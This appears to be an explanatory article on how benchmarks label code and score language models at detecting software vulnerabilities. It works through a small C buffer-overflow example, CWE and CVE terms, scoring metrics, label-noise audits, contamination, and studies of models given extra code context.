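# How benchmarks score language models on finding vulnerabilities in source code

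## What a model is asked when it is tested on finding vulnerabilities

A vulnerability-detection benchmark tests how well a language model identifies security flaws in source code. Its builders collect code samples for which they already know the correct answer, ask the model a question about each one, and compare its response with that answer. This research has grown quickly. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) covers 227 studies from January 2020 to June 2025, 106 of them from 2024 alone. It found the results hard to compare because studies often use their own datasets, metrics and ways of splitting the data. The question put to the model also varies between studies.

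The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means an attacker can read or change what they should not, or stop the system from working. Under the rules, a condition with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability. A fragile line of code is therefore not a vulnerability by itself, and whether it becomes one can depend on code elsewhere in the program.

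### A constructed example

For example, in a short C program, the function `handle_request` receives a name from an outside caller and passes it to `store_name`, which copies it into a 16-byte buffer. We assume that `name` always points to a valid string.

```c
 1  #include <stdio.h>
 2  #include <string.h>
 3
 4  static void store_name(const char *name) {
 5      char buf[16];
 6      strcpy(buf, name);
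 7      puts(buf);
 8  }
 9
10  int handle_request(const char *name) {
11      store_name(name);
12      return 0;
13  }
```

C ends every string with a zero byte, and `strcpy` copies bytes until it has copied that zero, whatever the size of the destination. A name of 15 characters takes 16 bytes and just fits in `buf`. With a name of 16 characters, `strcpy` writes one byte past the end of `buf`, and with a name of 40 characters it writes 25. The attacker chooses how many bytes go past the end and what they contain.

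The developer fixes the program in `handle_request`, which now rejects any name of 16 characters or more:

```c
 1  #include <stdio.h>
 2  #include <string.h>
 3
 4  static void store_name(const char *name) {
 5      char buf[16];
 6      strcpy(buf, name);
 7      puts(buf);
 8  }
 9
10  int handle_request(const char *name) {
11      if (strlen(name) >= 16)
12          return -1;
13      store_name(name);
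14      return 0;
15  }
```

The fix leaves `store_name` unchanged, so line 6 still copies without a check. The program is safe anyway because the function's one caller now rejects long names, and the keyword `static` prevents code in other files from calling `store_name` by name. Someone who reads only `store_name` cannot tell which version it comes from. Benchmarks treat a patched version like this one as the safe counterpart of the vulnerable version.

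### CWE and CVE

These tests take much of their vocabulary from two public catalogues. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of weakness. CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products. MITRE, the US organisation that maintains CWE, describes a weakness in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. One type of weakness can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities listed in CVE, across many products.

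The example fits CWE-787, Out-of-bounds Write, in which the program writes data past the end, or before the beginning, of the intended buffer. MITRE's *CWE-787* lists a crash among the consequences, but also a worse outcome in which the attacker overwrites control data, such as a function's return address, to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. One of the entry's examples closely resembles `store_name`. It looks up a hostname and copies it with `strcpy` into a 64-byte buffer without ensuring that it fits. CWE is a hierarchy, so CWE-787 has a more general parent (CWE-119) and more specific children, including CWE-120, for copying without checking the size of the input, and CWE-121, for overflows of a buffer on the stack, where C functions usually keep local variables such as `buf`.

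A CVE record describes a specific vulnerability. An organisation authorised by the CVE Program, often the product's maker, assigns the identifier and publishes the record. The record must name at least one affected product and give the vulnerability's type or cause. It should use CWE for this and may list several types. The CVE Program reserves identifiers beginning with CVE-1900- for examples, so a record for the example program above might have the identifier CVE-1900-0001, list the version without the length check as affected, and give CWE-787 as the cause. The CVE Program's rules forbid assigning real identifiers to flaws deliberately put into code for teaching or research. A sample written by a benchmark's builders can therefore have a CWE number but no CVE record of its own.

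The difference between a weakness and a vulnerability affects the scoring. The unchecked copy in the patched program is still a weakness in MITRE's sense, because a new caller without a length check would bring the flaw back, and a careful reviewer could reasonably advise a second check inside `store_name`. It is no longer a vulnerability, because no caller can send a long name there. A model that flags the patched program therefore gives a wrong answer, even though its advice is defensible. How unfair this is depends on the wording of the question. Kaniewski and colleagues note that researchers' prompts variously use "vulnerable", "buggy" and "insecure", and "insecure" invites a yes to the patched program much more readily than "vulnerable" does.

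### Detection, exploitation and repair

Detection means judging whether code contains a vulnerability. Exploitation means producing an input or a program that triggers the vulnerability, and repair means changing the code to remove it. In the example, a detector answers "vulnerable", an exploiter sends a 40-character name, and a repairer adds the length check. The check would work equally well in `store_name`, so a repair task can have more than one right answer.

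Researchers score exploitation and repair largely by running code. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 C and C++ tasks, the model must produce an input that crashes the program, and that input is run on the code before and after the fix. In Vul4Py, a set of 100 Python tasks, the model must write a patch and is given the files and line ranges to change. Both descriptions come from a comparison of security benchmarks in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026).

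*The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, points out that an exploit either works or does not, while nothing comparable confirms a judgement that code is safe. A long name that crashes the first version proves the flaw, but a thousand names that fail to crash the second version are only weak evidence that it is safe, because another name might crash it. The builders of a detection benchmark therefore need some other source for the correct answers, and the score can be no more reliable than that source.

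Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at the others. A model could crash the example by sending longer and longer strings without being able to identify the faulty line. It could also explain the overflow correctly but fail to take control of the program, because compilers can add checks that detect an overwritten stack and stop the program first.

Priyanshu and colleagues also distinguish detection from localization. In their terms, detection means deciding whether code that someone has already selected is vulnerable, and localization means finding which code to select. Giving a model `store_name` and `handle_request` is a large hint when the two functions are in a repository of several thousand files.

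### The four fields of a response

A full response to the vulnerable version might look like this:

```
verdict:      vulnerable
cwe:          CWE-120, CWE-787
location:     store_name, line 6
explanation:  handle_request passes name on without limiting its length,
              and strcpy then writes past the end of the 16-byte buffer buf.
```

Few benchmarks require all four fields. The verdict is by far the most common: 156 of the 227 studies that Kaniewski and colleagues reviewed use a yes-or-no question, typically in a form like "Is the following code vulnerable? Yes or No". PrimeVul, for example, which has 6,968 vulnerable C and C++ functions, supplies a function and scores the label. A yes-or-no answer is easy to collect and mark, but it contains neither the type of the flaw nor its cause. A model that answered "vulnerable" because it mistook the flaw for a memory leak in `buf` would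 earn the same mark as the response above.

Another 27 studies ask a yes-or-no question about a specific weakness, such as whether the code contains CWE-787. In 90 studies the model must choose the type of weakness itself, sometimes from a list in the prompt. The three counts overlap because a study can use more than one form of question. The response above gives two candidate types, and the one in the example's CVE record comes second. The rubric, the written rule for turning a response into a score, determines whether that answer gets full marks, some marks or none.

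Benchmarks that require a location differ mainly in how precise it must be. SecVulEval requires statements, VulDetectBench requires lines, and Priyanshu and colleagues' VLoc Bench requires files. VLoc Bench also reverses the usual task by giving the model a description of the weakness type and a whole repository, and having it return the files that contain the flaw. Information supplied in one benchmark can therefore be the answer in another, so a score for "finding vulnerabilities" means little unless the reader knows what the model was given and what it had to find. In the example, the response names `store_name`, where the unsafe write happens, but the fix changed `handle_request`, so a benchmark that takes its answer from the fix would mark the function as wrong.

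The explanation is the hardest field to score, because two correct explanations may share hardly any words. Some researchers therefore ask for a fixed format. *VERA*, the framework in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), requires the model to write its reasoning as a structured series of state changes, so that a program can check each one against the source code. The paper argues for this check because a model can reach a correct verdict through flawed reasoning, and can even identify a vulnerability step by step and then conclude that the code is safe.

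### Counting right and wrong verdicts

When a model is asked for a verdict, "vulnerable" is by convention the positive answer. Calling the first version of the example vulnerable is a true positive, and calling it safe is a false negative, or missed flaw. Calling the patched version vulnerable is a false positive, and calling it safe is a true negative.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 vulnerable and 100 safe samples, and a model answers as follows (the counts are invented):

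| | Model answers "vulnerable" | Model answers "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 vulnerable samples | 95 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| 100 safe samples | 80 false positives | 20 true negatives |

Precision is the share of the model's reports that are right, here 95 / (95 + 80), or 54%. Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that the model reports, here 95 / (95 + 5), or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe samples that the model calls vulnerable, here 80%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of vulnerable samples that it calls safe, here 5%. Recall and the FNR always add up to 100%.

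F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN) = 190 / 275 = 0.69

TP, FP and FN stand for the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot make up for very poor precision with perfect recall. On a balanced benchmark, though, a program that printed "vulnerable" for every sample would still have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, almost as good as the model in the table. F1 also gives no direct credit for recognising safe code, because the formula leaves out true negatives.

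Precision depends on the mix of samples as well as on the model. If the same model, with the same error rates, is given 900 safe samples instead of 100, it raises 720 false alarms alongside its 95 correct reports. Its precision falls from 54% to 12%, although its false positive rate is still 80%. Real software contains far more safe functions than vulnerable ones, so precision on a balanced test overstates how precise a model will be on a real codebase.

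The same formulas work for lists. If the correct answer is one file and the model names that file and one other, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.

### Real findings and false alarms

AI systems now report real flaws in large numbers. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had collected 37,966 candidate flaws from Claude. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this figure a true positive rate, which in most textbooks is another name for recall, but it is a share of reports and so a form of precision. It covers only the reviewed sixth of the candidates, and it counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as real. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security firm VulnCheck, is more critical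 of the same findings. It counted only 217 marked as fixed, and reported that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Even so, Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Yet when AWS asked 12 models, several of them from 2026, a single direct question about code whose safe samples were designed to look risky, 11 of them called roughly three quarters or more of the safe samples vulnerable. The two results are compatible because the share of confirmed reports leaves out the safe code that Claude read and did not report. Without a count of that code, nobody can calculate a false positive rate for the real-world findings.

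## Where the correct answers come from and how much code the model sees

Expert review is slow, so most builders of detection benchmarks take their answers from records of fixed bugs or write flawed programs themselves. Each source introduces its own errors. The amount of code the model sees also limits what a score means, because the model may not see enough to determine whether the code is vulnerable.

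### Labelling every function that a fix changes

Developers save changes to a program as commits, which record the lines that changed. Many CVE records link to the commit that fixed the vulnerability, and so does the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a US government catalogue that adds analysis to CVE records. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the builders of BigVul, CVEfixes, DiverseVul and similar datasets use these commits to label functions. They label the old version of every function that the commit changed as vulnerable. They label the new version as safe, along with every function that the commit did not change.

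The rule assumes that a security fix changes only vulnerable functions. It gives the running example these labels:

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| `handle_request` | vulnerable | safe |
| `store_name` | safe | safe |

A model that reports the unchecked `strcpy` in `store_name` therefore earns a false positive, even on the vulnerable program. The function marked vulnerable looks like this on its own:

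```c
int handle_request(const char *name) {
    store_name(name);
    return 0;
}
```

This code is dangerous only if `store_name` copies without a check, which the reader cannot see. Since `store_name` is identical in both versions, nobody can judge either function alone. The labels also depend on where the developer put the fix. If the length check had gone into `store_name`, the same vulnerability would have produced the opposite labels.

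*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) measured how often such labels are wrong. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They read the commit and any CVE report, then decided whether the function was the source of a vulnerability. They confirmed 39 of the BigVul functions, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul.

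In BigVul and DiverseVul, the most common cause of wrong labels (48% and 66% of them) was that a developer had to edit a function only because another function changed. If the developer in the example had given `store_name` a new parameter for the maximum length, every function that calls it would have needed an edit, and the rule would have marked all of them vulnerable. Another 31% of the wrong labels in each dataset came from unrelated edits in the same commit, such as changes to whitespace or comments. Devign's builders looked for security fixes by searching commit messages for security-related words, and 54% of its wrong labels came from commits that they had wrongly identified as security fixes.

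Ding and colleagues report similar checks on samples of 50 functions per dataset. They took the figures for BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul from an earlier check by the team that built DiverseVul.

| Dataset | Labels confirmed, reported by Ding and colleagues | Labels confirmed by Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% |
| CrossVul | 48% | |
| CVEfixes | 52% | |
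| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92% | |
| SVEN | 94% | |

The two columns differ partly because the samples are small and partly because the auditors defined a vulnerable function differently. When a developer could have fixed a flaw in either the calling or the called function, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable. They note that an earlier audit by Croft and colleagues accepted a function as vulnerable if it called one known to be vulnerable. The label on `handle_request` is therefore wrong under the first rule and correct under the second.

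Running the code gives evidence that depends less on a reader's opinion. *VulValidate* (2026) describes an audit in which AI agents rebuilt old versions of programs, wrote inputs to trigger each flaw, and ran the vulnerable and fixed versions. Of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, the audit confirmed the labels of 20,510 (57%), corrected 6,819 (19%) and left 8,520 (24%) unresolved. Two experts reviewed 581 of the functions blind and supported at least 90% of the confirmations and 92% of the corrections. Agreement with labels that other people had assigned by hand was more modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 to 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Running the code also doesn't settle which function is at fault. In the example, a long name crashes the program inside `store_name`, but only because `handle_request` let it through.

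### Filtering the labels

PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues' own dataset, merges BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul and labels a changed function vulnerable only if it passes one of two checks. A function passes OneFunc if it is the only one the commit changed. It passes NVDCheck if the NVD's description mentions it by name, or mentions its file and the commit changed no other function there. PrimeVul leaves out commits in which no function passes. It contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones from 755 projects. In a manual check, 86% of the OneFunc labels and 92% of the NVDCheck labels were correct.

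The filter removes many functions that a fix changes only incidentally, but it does not help with the running example. The developer changed only `handle_request`, so OneFunc labels it vulnerable. NVDCheck considers only functions that the commit changed, so `store_name` would be labelled safe even if the NVD's description named it. The filter also favours vulnerabilities with small, local fixes, since a commit that changes many functions is less likely to pass.

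Ding and colleagues also prevented two kinds of leakage between training and test data in PrimeVul. They found that 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes and 12.7% of those in BigVul had an exact copy in the training data, ignoring differences in spacing. PrimeVul has no such copies. It also splits its samples by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, so a model cannot train on a later fix and then be tested on the earlier flaw.

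StarCoder2's results show how much the older data inflated scores. After training on BigVul, this 7-billion-parameter code model reached an F1 of 0.68 on BigVul's test data but 0.03 on PrimeVul's. Training on PrimeVul raised the PrimeVul score only to 0.18. PrimeVul's test set has a smaller share of vulnerable functions than BigVul (2.7% against about 4.5%), which lowers F1 somewhat, but not by nearly this much.

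### Checking samples by hand

Datasets with careful manual labels tend to be small. SVEN has the most accurate labels in the table above, but only 1,606 functions and nine CWE types. Human review helps only if the reviewers judge individual functions. Devign had people review commits and then marked every function in an approved commit as vulnerable, so its labels are among the least accurate.

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui et al., 2025) introduces BenchVul, a benchmark meant to cover equally each weakness type in the Top 25, MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. The team merged seven public datasets containing 304,726 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, and removing duplicates cut these to about 100,000. They also updated the CWE labels from the NVD. Only 75% of PrimeVul's labels, 71% of BigVul's and 43% of DiverseVul's had matched the NVD's current ones. A language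 model then discarded changes unrelated to security. The lead author checked the remaining candidates by hand and kept only those that were real vulnerabilities, had the right CWE label and were self-contained, meaning that a reader can understand the fix from that function alone.

The benchmark has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed ones for each of the 25 weaknesses. Real code did not provide enough examples of every weakness. In the merged data, the most common Top 25 type, improper input validation (CWE-20), outnumbered the rarest, hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), by 166 to 1. To fill the gaps, the builders used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to invent attack scenarios, write vulnerable code for them and repair it, and GPT-4o to check each pair. Seven researchers then reviewed 275 pairs from the finished benchmark and judged 253 (92%) correct.

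A test on independent data can expose a weakness that a test on the training dataset misses. UniXcoder, a small code model, had an accuracy of 0.78 when Li and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The same model scored 0.52 on BenchVul, where guessing would score 0.50. BenchVul has clean labels, but its self-contained requirement excludes the running example and, if Risse and colleagues' findings below are typical, most real vulnerabilities. Some of its code comes from a language model, so it may resemble the code that other models write.

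### Writing flawed programs on purpose

Whoever writes a synthetic program inserts the flaw deliberately and so knows where it is. The best-known collection is Juliet, a suite of small test programs from the US National Security Agency that contains both flawed functions and corrected versions of them. Its labels are therefore correct for the intended flaws, but a program may contain others that its author did not notice.

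Juliet's file and function names reveal the correct answer by including the CWE number and the word "bad" or "good", and its comments point to the flaw. According to *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for finding vulnerabilities, these names and comments let a model infer the type of weakness without analysing the code. A benchmark's builders can remove them, but the code still follows templates and has little of the clutter of real software. The running example also has little clutter, since nearly all of its 13 lines relate to the flaw. By comparison, the average target function in JitVul, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities described below, is 696 lines long.

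### When the model may have seen the answer

Language models learn from large amounts of public text and code, which can include a CVE record, the commit that fixed the flaw and the benchmark itself. A model trained on the record of CVE-1900-0001 might recognise `handle_request` and answer "vulnerable" without working out where the bytes go. Researchers call this contamination. *OpenAnt* treats Juliet and many published CVE examples as likely training data. PrimeVul's split by date does not prevent this, because it controls only the training that researchers do themselves, not the model's earlier training.

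Memory does help models with a related task, finding the file that contains a bug. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real bug reports. Given only the text of a report, models named the faulty file up to 76% of the time, compared with up to 53% for other projects.

There is less sign so far of such an effect in vulnerability detection. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, tested eight models and 15 fine-tuned variants on 834 hand-picked samples from the Linux kernel. They compared older flaws with those from after the models' training cutoffs and found that contamination gave no measurable advantage. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* made a similar check on five C and C++ weakness types and found about the same rate of reasoning errors on newer CVEs as on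 older ones. One possible explanation is that a model that remembers a CVE also tends to answer "vulnerable" for the patched version, which cancels its gain on the vulnerable one.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) searched for PrimeVul's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages widely used for training, and found none. This is only weak evidence that models haven't trained on the functions, which come from public projects and could have entered the training data from other sources.

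A more direct remedy is to test on newer flaws. For each model, *JavaVulBench* (2026) splits its test CVEs into those published before and after the training cutoff, and reports a separate F1 for the later group. This method is becoming harder to apply. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that some current models have training data up to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of newer CVEs, and that several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, state no cutoff in the sources it examined. A CVE published after the cutoff may also describe a flaw whose fix was public before the cutoff.

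### Judging a function without the code around it

Even a correct label is of little use if the model cannot see the code that justifies it. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers published at leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% define vulnerability detection as deciding whether a single function is vulnerable. They also judged that none of the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable could be identified as such from the function alone. The two researchers agreed on this judgement in 98% of cases.

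In 43% to 52% of the functions, depending on the dataset, the missing information was the behaviour of another function. In 40% to 47% it was the arguments passed in, as in `store_name`. In the rest it was type declarations, global variables or the environment in which the program ran.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to write a reasonable surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable, as the first version of `handle_request` does to `store_name`. They succeeded for 82. At most eight of the 241 functions could therefore be classified from their code alone, and even for those eight, the researchers may just not have thought of a dangerous caller.

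This is a strict standard. A reader of `store_name` cannot be certain that it is vulnerable, but its unchecked `strcpy` into a small buffer is good reason to suspect it, and a model could beat chance by learning which patterns tend to be dangerous. The high scores that some papers report are harder to explain this way. To see what else might produce them, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop.

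| Dataset and measure | Best published result | Word counts only | Answering "vulnerable" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | about 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | about 0.65 |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | about 0.10 |

The last column follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, and it affects how to interpret the other two. BigVul's result is striking because a program that ignored word order came close to the best model. Devign's F1 is less informative, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score slightly higher. Accuracy is better evidence there, with word counts reaching 63% and the best model 68%. On DiverseVul, word counts were nearly useless. The experiment shows that a model could score well on BigVul without detecting vulnerabilities, but it does not prove that the published models did so.

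### Supplying the missing code

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* that poor scores come largely from missing code, and that adding the code raises them. Their CORRECT dataset has 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from 364 projects, covering 99 CWE types. A manual check of 50 pairs found 98% of the labels correct. For each function, they extracted the functions it calls, down two levels, and the relevant type declarations, macros and global variables. This extra code averages 13,249 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1,574 for the function itself.

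One of their cases, CVE-2017-7875, shows why the extra code can matter. A function stored the length of a growing message in a 16-bit number. Past 64 KB the number wrapped round to a small value, so the program reserved too little memory and then wrote beyond it. The fix stored the length in a larger type. When GPT-4o read the patched function alone, it still answered "vulnerable", because the helper function `erealloc` might return a null pointer if memory ran out. `erealloc` actually stops the program when memory runs out, but the model could not see its code.

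Li and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs. Given only the function, most models were 50% to 55% accurate. With the added code and CORRECT's stricter scoring, DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy and judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

The improvement comes only partly from the code, because the scoring changed too. On vulnerable code, the test is harder because the model earns credit only if a second model finds that its explanation matches the real flaw. On patched code, if the model reports some other problem, the strict mode prompts it to ignore that problem and look again, up to four times, which makes a false positive less likely.

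The prompt also includes the true CWE type and uses the comment "//potential" to mark the statements connected with the flaw. In the running example, the model would have a description of out-of-bounds writes and a mark beside the call to `store_name`. A reviewer of real code has neither of these large hints. Even with them, recall stayed below 0.5, so the best models missed more than half of the vulnerabilities.

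CORRECT supplies the functions that the target calls, but not the functions that call it. This is enough for the fix in the example, because the target is `handle_request` and the model would also see `store_name`. If the developer had put the check in `store_name` instead, the model would not have seen where `name` came from. To partly make up for this, the prompt marks which parameters are irrelevant to the flaw.

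### Letting the model fetch the code

JitVul and RepoPairBench tell the model which function to judge and let it choose what other code to read. The model acts as an agent, meaning that it can call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. If asked to judge `store_name`, it could look up the function's callers, open `handle_request` and see whether the length check is there.

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, built JitVul from 879 CVEs in PrimeVul, which gives 1,758 samples across 91 CWE types. The average repository has 2,956 code files. They compared a model that saw only the function, a model that also received up to five of the most similar callers and callees, and an agent that could list callers, list callees and fetch any function's definition. These are the shares of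 pairs in which GPT-4o judged both versions correctly:

| Prompt | Function only | Callers and callees added | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.0% | 1.0% | 17.6% |
| "Step by step" instruction | 15.0% | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Worked examples | 4.4% | 2.4% | 18.9% |
| Both | 17.6% | 18.8% | 18.9% |

Telling the model to reason step by step, with no extra code, brought most of the gain that the first row shows for the agent, so the table does not show that context is decisive. With both kinds of prompting, the agent's lead shrank to about one point. The agent helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini more, raising its best result from 11.8% to 20.2%. Every figure is below the 25% that coin flipping would give. Wrong labels cannot explain this, because PrimeVul's labels are about 86% to 92% accurate. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what share of their vulnerabilities involve more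 than one function, so fetching code may bring little benefit in many of the benchmark's cases.

The strongest evidence for fetching context comes from RepoPairBench, which Sun and Meng (2026) built in *DREA* from 100 pairs of Python functions with CVEs disclosed between 2021 and 2025. For each version, the model can inspect the whole repository as it stood at that commit. In one pair, from a library for managing draft records, the `publish` function looks safe because it calls a permission check. But the check tests only whether the user may publish in general, and by default anyone may. Other functions in the project pass the particular draft to the check, and comparing them with `publish` reveals the flaw. `store_name` is the reverse case, since it looks dangerous until the reader finds its caller.

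DREA, the system that Sun and Meng tested, splits the work between two models. A strong model forms a hypothesis about the flaw and says what evidence it needs, and a smaller one searches the repository and reports back. The table gives results for the function alone, followed by results with DREA:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% → 80% | 32% → 45% | 19% → 42% |
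| GLM-4.7 | 54% → 59% | 43% → 38% | 26% → 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42% → 53% | 25% → 28% | 21% → 30% |

All three models improved, although with 100 pairs the gains of eight or nine points for GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.2 could be partly due to chance. DeepSeek-V3.2's gain is too large for that, but the model still got at least one version wrong in 58 of the 100 pairs.

Sun and Meng then tested whether the gain came just from more code. When they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 the whole file containing the function, it judged 26% of pairs correctly. When they gave it the search tools directly, without the second model, it judged 24% correctly and its false positive rate rose to 64%. In that setup it read about 442,000 tokens of raw code per sample, compared with 88,000 for the strong model in DREA. Sun and Meng conclude that organised searching matters more than the volume of code. The comparison is somewhat imperfect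 because DREA's searcher is a different model from the one that searched alone.

DREA with DeepSeek-V3.2 used more tokens when it missed a vulnerability (1.7 million on average) than when it found one (1.2 million). This may only be because hard cases lead to longer searches. But according to a judge model, 55% of its correct "vulnerable" verdicts described the wrong flaw, which suggests trouble with reasoning as well as with access to code. Results also varied by type of flaw. DREA with DeepSeek-V3.2 got both versions right in about 70% of the pairs for two kinds of injection, in which untrusted input visibly flows into a dangerous operation. No model exceeded 20% for improper access control (CWE-284), where the flaw is often a missing check. The number of pairs for each type is small.

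## The verdict of vulnerable or not vulnerable

A benchmark that scores only the verdict compares the model's one-word answer with the sample's label. Over a whole test set, this gives a false positive rate (FPR) and a false negative rate (FNR). Accuracy, precision and F1 can all be calculated from those two rates and the proportion of vulnerable samples. None of these measures shows why the model answered as it did.

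A model should at least outscore a program that never reads the code. On a balanced set, always answering "vulnerable" gives an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Flipping a coin gives the same accuracy but an F1 of 0.50.

The score a program can get by always giving the same answer depends on the mix of samples. PrimeVul's test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so always answering "safe" is 97.3% accurate. In tests by Ding and colleagues, StarCoder2 reached 97.0% after training on PrimeVul. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) uses only vulnerable functions, so precision is always 1.0, accuracy equals recall, and a program that always answered "vulnerable" would get a perfect score.

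### Operating points

We can treat a model as rating how likely each sample is to be vulnerable and answering "vulnerable" when the rating passes a threshold. Suppose a model rates the vulnerable version of the example 0.8 and the patched one 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5 it calls both vulnerable, with 0.75 it gets both right, and with 0.9 it calls both safe. The model separates the two programs equally well in all three cases, but its benchmark score changes.

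The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the FPR at every possible threshold. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, called the operating point. If a model returns only verdicts, a benchmark can measure only that point.

Two models can therefore have the same accuracy but make opposite errors. Zibaeirad and Vieira asked models about older Linux kernel flaws and their patched versions. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples but recognised only 4.5% of the patched ones as safe. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and recognised 93.6%. Both were right about half the time. Zibaeirad and Vieira measure this difference with the Directional Failure Index, which is accuracy on vulnerable samples minus accuracy on safe ones. Averaged over two wordings of the question, the index was +94.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 and −85.5 for GPT-4.1-mini.

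If one model has both a lower FPR and a lower FNR than another, it is better at that test. If it is better on one rate and worse on the other, we cannot tell from the verdicts alone which model separates the samples better.

### The Vulnerability Detection Score and the Matthews correlation

Ding and colleagues designed the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) to compare detectors at an agreed point on the curve. It is the FNR that a detector reaches while its FPR stays at or below a cap r:

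VD-S = FNR at FPR ≤ r

The PrimeVul paper sets r, the highest false positive rate allowed, to 0.5%, though anyone using the score can choose another cap. On PrimeVul's test set, this cap allows 126 false alarms among the 25,216 safe functions. The evaluator lowers the detector's threshold as far as the cap permits, and VD-S is the percentage of vulnerable functions that the detector still misses, so lower scores are better. StarCoder2 scored 89.6%, finding about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions.

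Models can rank differently on VD-S than on F1. On BigVul, StarCoder2 had a higher F1 than UniXcoder (0.68 against 0.65) but a worse VD-S (69.1% against 62.3%), so a developer who can tolerate few false alarms would choose UniXcoder.

VD-S needs a number for every sample, such as a classifier's probability, so that the evaluator can move the threshold. It does not work for a chat model that returns only "vulnerable" or "safe" and has an FPR of 40%. The FPR cap is also a matter of judgement. A detector with an FPR of 0.5% would still raise 5,000 false alarms in a codebase with a million safe functions.

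The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) works with bare verdicts. It treats verdicts and labels as two lists of ones and zeros and measures how strongly they correlate:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a perfect detector scores 1, a coin flip about 0, and a detector that is always wrong −1. A program that always gives the same answer makes the denominator zero, and evaluators by convention score it 0. The invented model from the first section has an F1 of 0.69 but an MCC of only 0.23, because the MCC also depends on true negatives, and the model has few. The MCC still describes a detector at only one operating point.

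### The AWS Deception Benchmark

AWS built its Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026, to measure false positive and false negative rates on code that is hard to judge. It has 14,822 samples in 16 languages, covering more than 70 CWE categories, and roughly half are vulnerable. AWS wrote every sample for the benchmark, which avoids testing models on code they saw in training.

Of the 9,695 scored samples, 6,988 are code-level cases, in which a vulnerable and a safe version differ by a subtle fix and both look suspicious. The safe version of a web endpoint might pass user input to a database, which looks like an injection flaw, but use a form of query that prevents the input from changing the command. The other 2,707 are environment-gated cases, in which the code stays the same and the deployment changes. For instance, a network rule may block the requests that an attacker would need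 the server to send. In the running example, this would be like putting the unfixed program behind a gateway that rejects names longer than 15 characters.

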